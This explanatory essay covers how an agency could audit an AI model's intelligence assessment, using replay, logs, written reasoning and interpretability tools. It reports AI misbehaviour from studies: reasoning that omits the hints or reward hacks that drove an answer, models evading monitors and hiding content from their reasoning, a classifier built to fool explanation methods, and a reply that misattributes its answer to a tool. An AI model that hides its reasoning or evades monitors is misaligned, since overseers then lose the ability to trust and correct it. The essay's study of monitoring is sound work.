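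The method assumes that the chance of losing a record doesn't depend on the action it records. In a simulation where the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that left no visible trace at the end, the interval contained the true value only 18.7% of the time and was almost as narrow as before. Someone trying to hide actions would produce this kind of loss, so the method suits records lost through faulty equipment better than records lost through deliberate concealment.

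### Why replay can give a different answer

The log entry holds everything an engineer needs to put the warehouse question to the same model again, but the answer may still differ, even at temperature 0, when the model always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a 2025 experiment in which a large Qwen3 model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

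The cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, the result rounds back to 1,000, and adding the other 4 changes nothing. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real processors keep more digits, but they do billions of additions for each word of output.

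A model's answer can depend on how busy the server was. The server handles several requests together in a batch, and the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of addition. Many engineers had attributed the varying order to a GPU's many cores finishing at unpredictable times, but Thinking Machines Lab showed that repeating the same multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result.

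Hardware and batch size can also change a model's output. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the twelve combinations. In one example, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the rest of the text differed. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these variations are negligible for words with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A close choice between "likely" and "unclear" would fall in that range.

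### Making replay exact

Yuan and colleagues nearly eliminated the variation by calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. Thinking Machines Lab kept the 16-bit numbers but rewrote the software to always add in the same order, whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 Feynman answers came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten software took 42 seconds to process 1,000 requests, instead of 26.

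LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) applies this method to SGLang, a popular program for serving models, with an average slowdown of 34%. The SGLang version also generates random numbers from a stored seed, so an engineer can reproduce an answer even when sampling is on. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needs exact repeatability can cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%, which can slow other users' requests.

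The slowdown from making outputs repeatable has since shrunk. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that many fast routines are already repeatable, and that outputs vary because the software switches between routines as the batch changes. Their system sets the choice of routine in advance. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing repeatable modes. Without such a measure, changing only the load on the server altered 33 of 1,319 answers to a set of arithmetic problems.

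Xin and colleagues write an answer *y* as

*y* = F(*x*, *s*; *M*, *D*, *T*; *B*)

where *x* is the prompt, *s* the random seed, *M* the model's code and weights, *D* the serving program and hardware, *T* the choices fixed in advance and *B* the state of the batch. Their system makes *B* irrelevant, so the server no longer has to be idle for a replay. The agency still has to log the other five and keep them available. In practice that means storing old weights and old versions of the serving program, and possibly keeping a few old GPUs.

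### Removing one document

Exact replay lets an inspector test whether the fourth report caused the answer "likely". The inspector first reruns the logged query unchanged to confirm that it returns "likely", then reruns it with the same seed and settings but without the fourth report. If the answer is now "unclear", the report made a difference in the run the commander relied on. The log alone can't establish this because, as *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* acknowledges, audit trails show the order of events but not their causes.

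If "likely" was only slightly more probable than the alternative, however, almost any change to the prompt could have changed the answer, including an extra blank line. The inspector should therefore also make a few changes that ought not to matter. If those change the answer too, the result is better evidence of a close call than of the fourth report's influence.

Repeating the comparison with different seeds measures the report's usual effect, and more runs make the result more precise. If "likely" appears in 70% of runs with the report and 20% without it, the difference of 50 percentage points has a margin of error of about 12 points with 100 runs of each kind, and about 38 with ten of each. The inspector should also try removing reports in pairs, since two of them describe the missile crates.

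Agents are harder to replay because the world has changed since the original run. The satellite tool would return a new picture, so the replay has to give the agent the one saved in the log. If the investigator alters the run and the agent requests something it didn't request originally, the log contains no response to that request, and the investigator has to stop or make one up.

### What an approval record shows

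The warehouse entry shows that someone using supervisor S-22's account opened the draft and clicked "approve" 42 seconds later. Whether that counts as authorisation depends on which system made the record. In Zhao's example, the company claims that a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions has no matching record. The draft internet standard that Zhao cites states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

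A stronger record ties the approval to particular content. The company's policy requires a permission, issued before sending, that names the recipient and includes the attachment's hash. The supervisor could similarly sign a hash of the paragraph about the warehouse. If the analyst changed the wording afterwards, the hash would no longer match. Counting approvals can still be misleading, because the policy lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once, so thirty approved documents may come from a single click.

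Zhao lists what the approver understood among the things that even complete records can't show. Timing can count against a claim of careful review but can't confirm one. The supervisor couldn't have read six reports in 42 seconds, but might have read them earlier in the day. A twelve-minute gap would be consistent with either careful reading or a phone call.

It would help slightly if the log also recorded which reports the supervisor opened and how often each supervisor changes or rejects a draft. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* suggests that hospitals investigating errors check how often clinicians accept a model's notes with minimal edits. Four hundred approvals in a row without a change would be a reason to look closer, although the drafts might all have been good. Once supervisors know about these measures, they can also leave a report open without reading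 it.

### Secrets, retention and access

Replaying the query requires the full text of the six reports, but copying them into a log creates another place from which a spy could steal them. AuditWeave can instead store a hash of each report, which lets the inspector confirm that a report in the archive is the one the system retrieved. If the archive has since deleted or revised the report, nobody can recover the original text from the hash or replay the query.

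Bindschaedler and colleagues keep the text but encrypt each event with its own key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys. The software derives all the event keys from one key for the whole batch, so a court order for the batch key would expose every event in the batch. If the agency loses the encrypted text, the hashes still prove that a log existed, but no one can recover its contents.

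Such a log also holds personal data about analysts, informants and people who live near the warehouse. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* recommends logging as little personal or sensitive content as possible, and warns against using logs to watch employees. Deleting an entry would break the hash chain, but an agency can leave the entry in place and make its text unreadable, and the hashes will still match. To do this, the agency has to re-encrypt any other entries in the batch that it wants to keep, then destroy the batch key, because the software could otherwise use that key to derive the entry's own key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that whether this satisfies privacy law depends on the jurisdiction.

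*No Decision Without a Record* notes that the EU's AI Act requires the logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. According to Zhao, the logging duties for one main group of these systems start in December 2027. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for defence or national security, but it offers a point of comparison. Six months would have been enough for the inspector who asked about the warehouse after two months, but it would be far too short if an informant turned out years later to be a double agent. An agency could keep the full text for a short time and the hashes for decades, but it could then no longer replay old queries.

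An inspector general, the official who audits and investigates a US agency from within, needs to be able to search the whole log. A Merkle proof shows that entry 48,211 is genuine, but the agency chose which entry to hand over, and the analyst's other queries about the warehouse may be in entries it left out. The system should also record the inspector's searches, so that others can later see who read what.

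A court may receive only a redacted copy of an entry, and blacking out one informant's name changes the entry's hash, so the court can't check the copy against the original hash. The recorder can avoid this problem by hashing each field separately and then hashing those hashes together. A judge could then check the disclosed fields and see only hashes for the rest. The agency has to set this up before the recorder writes the entry.

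The supplier's access to prompts depends mainly on who runs the servers. On its own servers, a supplier can usually read and keep every prompt, unless a protected machine prevents it. If the model runs on the agency's classified network, the supplier need not see any. Prompts could still leave in error reports and usage statistics, or through the supplier's engineers when they come to fix a fault. The agency should therefore check what its software sends out and log what visiting engineers open. Cutting the supplier off completely can make faults harder to fix, because its engineers may know the model best and can't diagnose a fault that nobody reports to them. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* suggests that organisations share signed references and short summaries instead of raw logs. The agency could send the supplier the model version, the type of error and the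 hash of the log entry, without the prompt itself.

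## The model's written reasoning as an explanation

The log entry for the warehouse query has no field for what the model wrote before it answered. Many current models write a long working text, called written reasoning or a chain of thought, before they answer. For the warehouse query, it might have included a passage like this invented one: "Two reports describe missile crates going in during March. The guard doubled in April. No report describes a removal. On balance, likely." Written reasoning is usually a better guide to why the model gave its answer than the answer alone. But it can leave out whatever tipped the model towards "likely", and an inspector who found this passage in the log would naturally take it as the reason for the answer.

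### How the text arises

Most models go through a fixed number of processing steps for each word. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model can write down an intermediate result, which becomes part of the text it processes for the next word. To multiply 17 by 24, it might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68 so that it can then add them.

Users of earlier models got them to write out their reasoning by adding "think step by step" to the prompt. Developers now train models to do this. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes this training as a search for reasoning that helps the model reach high-scoring answers. In this form of reinforcement learning, software typically has the model attempt a problem many times, scores the final answers, and adjusts the weights to make the reasoning in the successful attempts more probable. OpenAI tries not to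 penalise what the reasoning contains, so that training gives the model no incentive to leave things out.

This procedure rewards useful reasoning, which is not necessarily a complete account. The model also has access to the whole prompt throughout, so a word in it can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning. The analyst asked whether the warehouse "still" stores missiles, which presupposes that it once did and could push the model towards "likely" while the reasoning discusses only crates and guards.

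The reasoning can also repeat a mistake that arose before it began. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how models, including versions of Claude and Qwen, respond to sources of varying quality, with written reasoning switched on and off. In both modes, the models responded to whether a source sounded methodical but not to whether its statistics were possible. On the study's index, sources with impossible numbers scored within 0.03 of sources with valid ones. If one of the six reports had backed a guess with impossible figures, the rationale might cite the report's seemingly careful method and give the inspector no sign of the error.

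### Testing with a planted hint

To find out whether reasoning omits a cause, researchers need a case where they already know the cause. They can create one by planting a hint:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B.
3. Keep the cases where the answer changes to B.
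4. Check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues used an early form of this test in 2023. They arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often, but their written justifications did not mention the pattern.

In its 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason. It used six kinds of hint, including a user's stated opinion and a message saying the answer had been obtained through unauthorised access. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. More reinforcement learning, scored only on final answers, raised the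 rate of mentions at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) ran a similar test on 12 models with published weights and compared the reasoning with the final answer. In 10,506 cases where a misleading hint had influenced the result, the mentions divided as follows:

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
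|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning mentions the hint** | 32.3% | 55.4% |
| **Reasoning doesn't mention it** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The reasoning mentioned the hint in 87.7% of cases, but the answer mentioned it in only 32.8%. An inspector who had only the answers would have missed two-thirds of the influences, while one who also had the reasoning would have missed about an eighth. The rates varied widely, and for some models and some types of hint, the hint was mentioned in the reasoning but not in the answer more than 90% of the time. The overall rate for reasoning is far above Anthropic's figures from the year before, but the studies tested different models, so the difference doesn't measure progress.

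Random sampling complicates these tests because the model's answer can change between runs even without the hint. Suppose the model answers B in 20 of 100 runs without the hint and in 60 of 100 runs with it. About 20 of those 60 answers would probably have been B anyway, so the hint decided about 40. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 30 of the 60 runs, the simple rate is 50%. But the rate among the 40 runs that the hint decided could be as high as 75%, if all 30 mentions occurred in those runs.

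In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released much of OpenAI's test data with a filter for questions where this noise dominates. The filter uses cross-fitting, in which one part of the data selects the questions and another supplies the score, so a lucky run can't both get a question into the test and improve its result.

### When the reasoning is informative

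A model can easily leave a hint out of its reasoning because it needs no working to copy it. Other tests cover a wider range of tasks and measure monitorability, which OpenAI defines as how well a monitor can predict relevant properties of a model's behaviour. The monitor is usually a second AI model that reads the first one's output. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body, uses the word more broadly to mean how well people can tell, from all the available evidence, what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. An inspector reading the warehouse log does the same job as a monitor, but months later.

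OpenAI built 13 evaluations. Some plant hints. Others use problems with few possible solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires particular theorems, and check whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took. A third group checks whether the monitor can predict a measurable property of the result, such as cheating on a programming task. The score is

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

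Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the monitor catches, and specificity is the share of other cases that it clears. A monitor that caught 80% of the answers that relied on a hint and cleared 90% of the rest would score 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flagged every answer would score zero because its specificity would be zero.

In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better with the reasoning than with actions and outputs alone. Longer reasoning made models easier to monitor. OpenAI also found that a smaller model reasoning at length could match a larger model reasoning briefly and be easier to monitor, though it needed more computing. An agency that expects to account for its answers might accept the extra computing. But one test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, gave very low scores. This matters for the warehouse, where the analyst's leading question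 is one of the suspected causes.

Written reasoning is most useful as evidence when a model can't do the task without it. If the analyst had supplied forty shipping manifests and asked how many crates remained, the model might have had to write out running totals, which an auditor could check line by line to find where a count went wrong. But the model could weigh six short reports and reach "likely" without writing out any steps, so its rationale might be an argument for an answer it had already reached.

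In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several laboratories (2025) acknowledge that monitoring a model's written reasoning will miss some misbehaviour. They still recommend investing in it alongside other safety methods, because every known method is imperfect. They also warn that models' reasoning may not stay monitorable, and ask developers to consider how their design decisions affect this.

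### Asking for an explanation afterwards

The inspector could also ask the warehouse model why it answered "likely" two months earlier. The model has no memory of the run, so it would write a new passage to fit whatever text the inspector supplies, as a different model could. The original reasoning could have affected the answer because it came first, but an explanation written afterwards could not, even if the analyst asked for it seconds later.

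Follow-up questions can still bring out new information. OpenAI kept the original prompt, reasoning and answer in the model's context and asked questions such as whether it had made meaningful use of the hint. Monitors then did better, especially where the model had originally reasoned little, and asking repeatedly helped further. They improved less when they saw only the model's replies and not the reasoning before them. OpenAI calls the results preliminary and tried only a few kinds of question.

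An inspector who uses this method should therefore keep both the reply and the reasoning behind it. "Did the word 'still' affect your answer?" is itself a leading question, so a "yes" would be weak evidence. But it would give the inspector a reason to replay the query with neutral wording, which tests the effect directly.

### Where things stand in late 2026

The argument from necessity is getting weaker because models can do more without writing anything down. AISI, which tests frontier models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make these models monitorable are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI had expected, according to the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

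凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. Earlier models in the tests had managed problems that would take about six minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, but the change is large. Even if one model has to write out its totals to count crates, its successor may not.

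AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, although they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use without being told to. In simulated tests, recent models were also more likely than earlier ones to get past monitors that had access only to their actions.

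OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked for causes using two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model performs without written reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning contains.

Performance without written reasoning improves as perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a base model, fresh from its initial training on text, predicts the next word. For *n* words to which the model gave probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, it is

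perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

If the model gives every correct word a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Developers try to lower perplexity because doing so generally produces more capable models. The loss of visible working is therefore partly a by-product of improving models. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the correlation and calls on all frontier laboratories to publish it for their own models, as OpenAI has done. Some changes to a model's architecture also reduce visible working.

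The evidence on how well models can control their reasoning is less consistent. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at it, and that they got worse with more post-training (training after the initial stage) and with longer reasoning. In November it found that reinforcement learning, which is part of post-training, can increase control, as can training on model-written text. The effect may depend on how a developer trains the model.

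It also differs between developers. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher for control than all current models. Researchers didn't know this when the model was released because the benchmark didn't exist yet. An agency would need results for the particular model it buys.

OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. AISI finds that other methods, including reading a model's internal activity, can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. Reasoning text is still worth having, but an agency shouldn't assume that it will be as informative in newer models.

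### Training pressure on the text

A developer can accidentally make the reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were cases of reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without properly doing the task, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't otherwise work.

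According to the passage that Cheng quotes, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126 for example, the number not mentioned would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. Yet hacking would have appeared to decline in a search of the reasoning for suspicious words.

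Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although it comes from one small run. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give it as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Training can also push the other way. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the answer:

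I(reasoning; answer) = H(answer) − H(answer | reasoning)

H is entropy, which measures how spread out repeated answers are across groups. If "likely" and "unclear" are equally probable before a reader sees the reasoning, H is 1 bit. If the reasoning lets the reader predict the answer with 90% confidence, H falls to about 0.47 bits, so the reasoning has supplied about 0.53 bits.

Bakker and Anwar tested this method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor: one had learned to shorten it, one had been trained against a monitor, and one had been trained on synthetic documents. Monitoring improved for all three, and also for models with undamaged reasoning, whose text became more relevant to the final answer. The method needs no monitor during training, so it doesn't teach a model to satisfy one. However, predicting an answer is easier than explaining it, because a rationale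 that ends "so the answer is likely", followed by the answer, predicts it perfectly no matter what reasoning it leaves out.

For the warehouse model, the risk is the contractor's fine-tuning. If the contractor scored the reasoning on how much it read like a well-argued agency report, the model could have learned to omit influences on its answer that didn't fit a tidy argument, much as Google's model did. The lineage record should therefore state whether any stage of training scored the reasoning text, and on what criteria.

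### Reading the warehouse rationale

The inspector can use the logged rationale to decide what to check.

| In the rationale | What the inspector may infer | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| "Two reports describe missile crates" | The model's text drew attention to these reports, which may have affected the answer | Read both reports, then replay the query without them |
| "The guard doubled in April" | This may have been a reason or only supporting detail | Replay without the report on the guard |
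| "No report describes a removal" | The text treats the silence as evidence, though the search may have missed a report | Search the archive for removals |
| No mention of the word "still" | Nothing about whether the wording mattered | Replay with a neutral question |

A rationale can also reveal a mistake. If it dated the crates to March 2026 but the date in the report was March 2025, the inspector would have a likely source of error without running anything. Finding no mistakes is weaker evidence, because the rationale may omit something that affected the answer.

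All this assumes that the agency has the full text of the model's reasoning. Some suppliers provide only a summary, often written by another model, or nothing at all. When OpenAI compared its models with outside models in 2025, it chose outside models whose full reasoning was available, such as Kimi K2 Thinking. Contracts may also forbid customers from logging the reasoning.

A summary can leave out a cause even when the model's full reasoning mentions it. Suppose the full reasoning contained the sentence "the question implies that missiles were there before", and the summariser dropped it as a minor point. The inspector would read only about crates and guards, and couldn't tell whether the model or the summariser had left out the question's wording. In the test of 12 models, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* found that 55.4% of the influences appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer.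 An agency would miss all of these if the reasoning were hidden, and an unknown share of them if it saw only a summary.

An agency can ask in its contract for the full text of the model's reasoning, at least for answers used in an assessment. If the supplier will release only a summary, the log should label it as a summary and name the model that wrote it. Otherwise a later inspector could mistake it for the text the warehouse model produced before answering "likely".

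## Explanations computed from the model itself

Some methods explain a model's output by changing the input and measuring how the output responds, or by reading and altering the numbers inside the model. They don't depend on what the model writes about itself. Researchers developed many of these methods on simpler models, such as those that detect objects in satellite images.

### Which part of the picture mattered

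Suppose a classifier marks a vehicle outside the warehouse as a "launcher" with a score of 0.9. An analyst wants to know how much of that came from region A, a long tube on the vehicle, and how much from region B, the wheel tracks behind it. Software covers one or both regions and runs the classifier again:

| Regions visible | Score for "launcher" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| A only | 0.5 |
| B only | 0.3 |
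| A and B | 0.9 |

A region's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the score, averaged over every order in which the regions could appear. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members. If the tube appears first, it adds 0.4 (from 0.1 to 0.5). If it appears after the tracks, it adds 0.6 (from 0.3 to 0.9). Its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. The tracks add 0.2 if they appear first and 0.4 if they appear after the tube, so their Shapley value is 0.3. The two values sum to 0.8, which is the rise in the score from 0.1 with neither region to 0.9 with both.

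With *n* regions, the value of region *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum covers every set *S* of regions that leaves out *i*. |*S*| is the number of regions in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only those regions are visible. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the regions in which exactly the regions in *S* come before *i*.

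An analyst could easily misread the tracks' Shapley value of 0.3 as the amount the score would fall without them. Covering the tracks actually lowers the score by 0.4, from 0.9 to 0.5. The two figures differ because the tube and the tracks together add 0.2 more than the sum of what each adds alone, and the Shapley value splits this bonus equally between them. That is a fair way to share out credit, but covering the tracks and running the model again is the direct way to find out what the score would have been without them.

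Each extra region doubles the number of pictures to test, so 20 regions need more than a million. SHAP, a popular method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, includes ways to estimate the values from a sample. The analyst must also choose what to put in place of a covered region. A grey square is unusual in a satellite picture, so the classifier may react to the square itself.

A saliency map is quicker to compute because it takes a single backward pass through the network. Software calculates how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, then colours the most influential pixels. But the map measures only the effect of tiny changes. If the tube is so distinctive that the score has levelled off near its maximum, darkening the tube slightly makes no difference, and the map may leave it blank.

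### Tests that shook confidence in these methods

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. A saliency map that reflects what the network learned should change completely under this test. Plain gradient maps did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method at the time, hardly did. Guided backpropagation mostly traced the edges in the picture, which can look convincing because edges outline the objects.

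Krishna and colleagues reported in 2022 that common explanation methods often disagree about which inputs mattered most, and that practitioners had no principled way to choose between them. Some disagreement is reasonable because gradients and Shapley values measure different things, but an inspector with two conflicting results still doesn't know which one to put in a report.

A supplier could also design a model to produce misleading explanations. In 2020, Slack and colleagues built a classifier that used race to make predictions from real criminal records. SHAP and a similar method, LIME, test a model on many altered records, which tend to look artificial. The classifier detected the altered records and used a harmless feature for them instead, so the explanations often pointed to that feature. An agency that suspects its supplier should therefore test with real pictures, or with edited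 ones realistic enough to pass as real.

Researchers later planted known flaws in models and checked whether explanation methods could find them. In 2022 Adebayo and colleagues trained image models to rely on misleading signals and found that explanations were poor at revealing a signal the user didn't already suspect. In 2023 Casper and colleagues planted hidden triggers in an image classifier and tried 16 attribution methods, which regularly failed to pick out the trigger even in pictures that contained it. An attribution map can still help to test a specific suspicion, such as that the classifier relies on a caption strip along the edge of the picture, but it gives little assurance that no other such flaw exists.

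### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use models they can read for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An explanation that is simpler than the model must differ from it somewhere, since otherwise it could replace the model. If it matches the model in 90% of cases, the user doesn't know whether the case at hand is in the other 10%. A saliency map shows which pixels mattered to the model but not how the model used them. In Rudin's example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on one picture of a dog look nearly the same.

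Rudin also disputes that readable models are less accurate, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial program whose formula is secret, to predict reoffending. Rudin and colleagues found that a few lines of rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS did.

Image data doesn't have meaningful columns, and nobody has written a short list of rules for recognising a launcher from pixels. Rudin's group has built networks that compare parts of an image with stored examples, so that a user can see which example each part resembled. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that changes too small for a person to notice, such as those from image compression, could alter these resemblances. The network may therefore measure similarity differently from how a user would judge it.

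Also in 2019, the philosopher Alex John London responded to the demand for explanations more generally, arguing that evidence of reliability should count for more than an explanation. Doctors prescribe some drugs because trials have shown that they work, even though nobody fully understands how. This argument works well for vehicle detection, where testers can count errors on pictures with known contents. It is weaker for the missiles in the warehouse, because the agency may never learn whether "likely" was right.

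Rudin's advice can still apply to the step where evidence becomes a judgement, though not to language models as a whole, because no readable set of rules can draft an assessment. The agency could use the model only to extract dates, places and sources from the six reports into a table, which a second analyst can check against the originals. An analyst's judgement or a written rule would then determine whether the table supports "likely". The drawback is that the model could no longer flag a pattern for which the table has no column.

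### Probes

A language model processes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes them as the numbers between the words that go in and the words that come out. Activations may reflect an influence that the written reasoning omits, such as the word "still" in the analyst's question.

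A probe tests for one property chosen in advance. To find out whether the model registers that a report may be deceptive, researchers collect hundreds of reports labelled "deceptive" or "sound" and record the activations for each. They then fit a simple formula:

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation, and *b* is a constant. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A high score means the activations resemble those for the deceptive reports.

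A probe can be accurate even if the model does not use the property. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang gave words random labels and found that some probes learned those too, which shows that a powerful probe can succeed by memorising. A causal test is to add a multiple of *w* to the activations as the model runs. If "likely" then becomes less probable, and random changes of the same size have no such effect, the model probably uses something close to what the probe measures. Even then, the probe accounts for only one property and leaves the rest of the answer unexplained.

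### Features from sparse autoencoders

Researchers also want to find properties that nobody thought to test for. They could look at single neurons, the units that produce individual activations, but many seem to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network that represents more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over many neurons.

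A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It is a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Each *d*ᵢ is a fixed pattern of activations, called a feature, and *f*ᵢ is its strength. Training penalises reconstruction errors and the sum of the strengths, so most strengths end up at zero. A person or another model then names each feature from the texts where it is strongest.

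In 2024 Anthropic used an autoencoder to extract millions of features from the internal activations of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was most active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers raised it to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge, which showed that the feature affected the output. Together, the features accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. The unrecovered variation can greatly affect performance. When OpenAI passed GPT-4's activations through its own autoencoder that year, the model performed like one trained with roughly a tenth of the computing.

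In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple probes detected harmful requests better than autoencoder features did. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Neel Nanda, questions the value of its 2024 work on autoencoders.

Individual neurons may be easier to interpret than researchers thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the early image model behind much of the evidence. Researchers could make sense of almost no neurons in that model's last layer, but they could make sense of 99–100% of them after ordinary improvements to its design, with the same size and training data. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites Goodfire's finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron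 activations in one type of language model raised the loss by only 2.9%. If Cammarata's working hypothesis holds up, an agency with a model's weights could study its neurons directly, without an autoencoder. But as testingthewaters points out, nobody outside the laboratories knows whether the hypothesis holds for their closed models.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph estimates how the active features led to an answer, one output word at a time. A list of those features doesn't show this. The software runs the model on the prompt, finds the active features, and uses gradients to estimate how much each one contributed to later features and to the output. It then drops the weak links, leaving a diagram that a person can follow.

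Anthropic published a set of these graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. The model answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph ran from Dallas through features for Texas to the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model worked out the state as an intermediate step.

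*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses a graph on a case closer to an inspector's work. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a software tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91" was active while the model was still processing the question, and it outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" that the tool's result had triggered. So the model had computed the answer in advance and largely ignored the tool's result, though someone reading its reply would assume the figure came from the tool.

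Such clear results are in the minority. Anthropic's 2025 study reports satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried. Understanding one graph took them a few hours, even for prompts of tens of words, and six intelligence reports could contain thousands of words. The graphs also take as given which earlier words the model drew on at each step, without explaining why it drew on them. They therefore can't show why the model relied on the fourth report and not the fifth for the warehouse answer, which is much of what the inspector most wants to know.

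### Translating activations into text

Features and graphs need an expert to interpret them. In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced a method that produces ordinary sentences. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both starting as copies of the model under study:

1. The first, the verbaliser, receives one list of activations in place of a word and writes a description of under 500 tokens.
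2. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the original activations.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that make the recovery more accurate.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average)

If always guessing the average gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstructor's error is 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. The versions for Claude reached 0.6 to 0.8. The measure covers the activations at only one layer and counts all variation in them equally, whether or not it affects the output, so these scores don't mean that the text contains 60–80% of the reasons for an answer.

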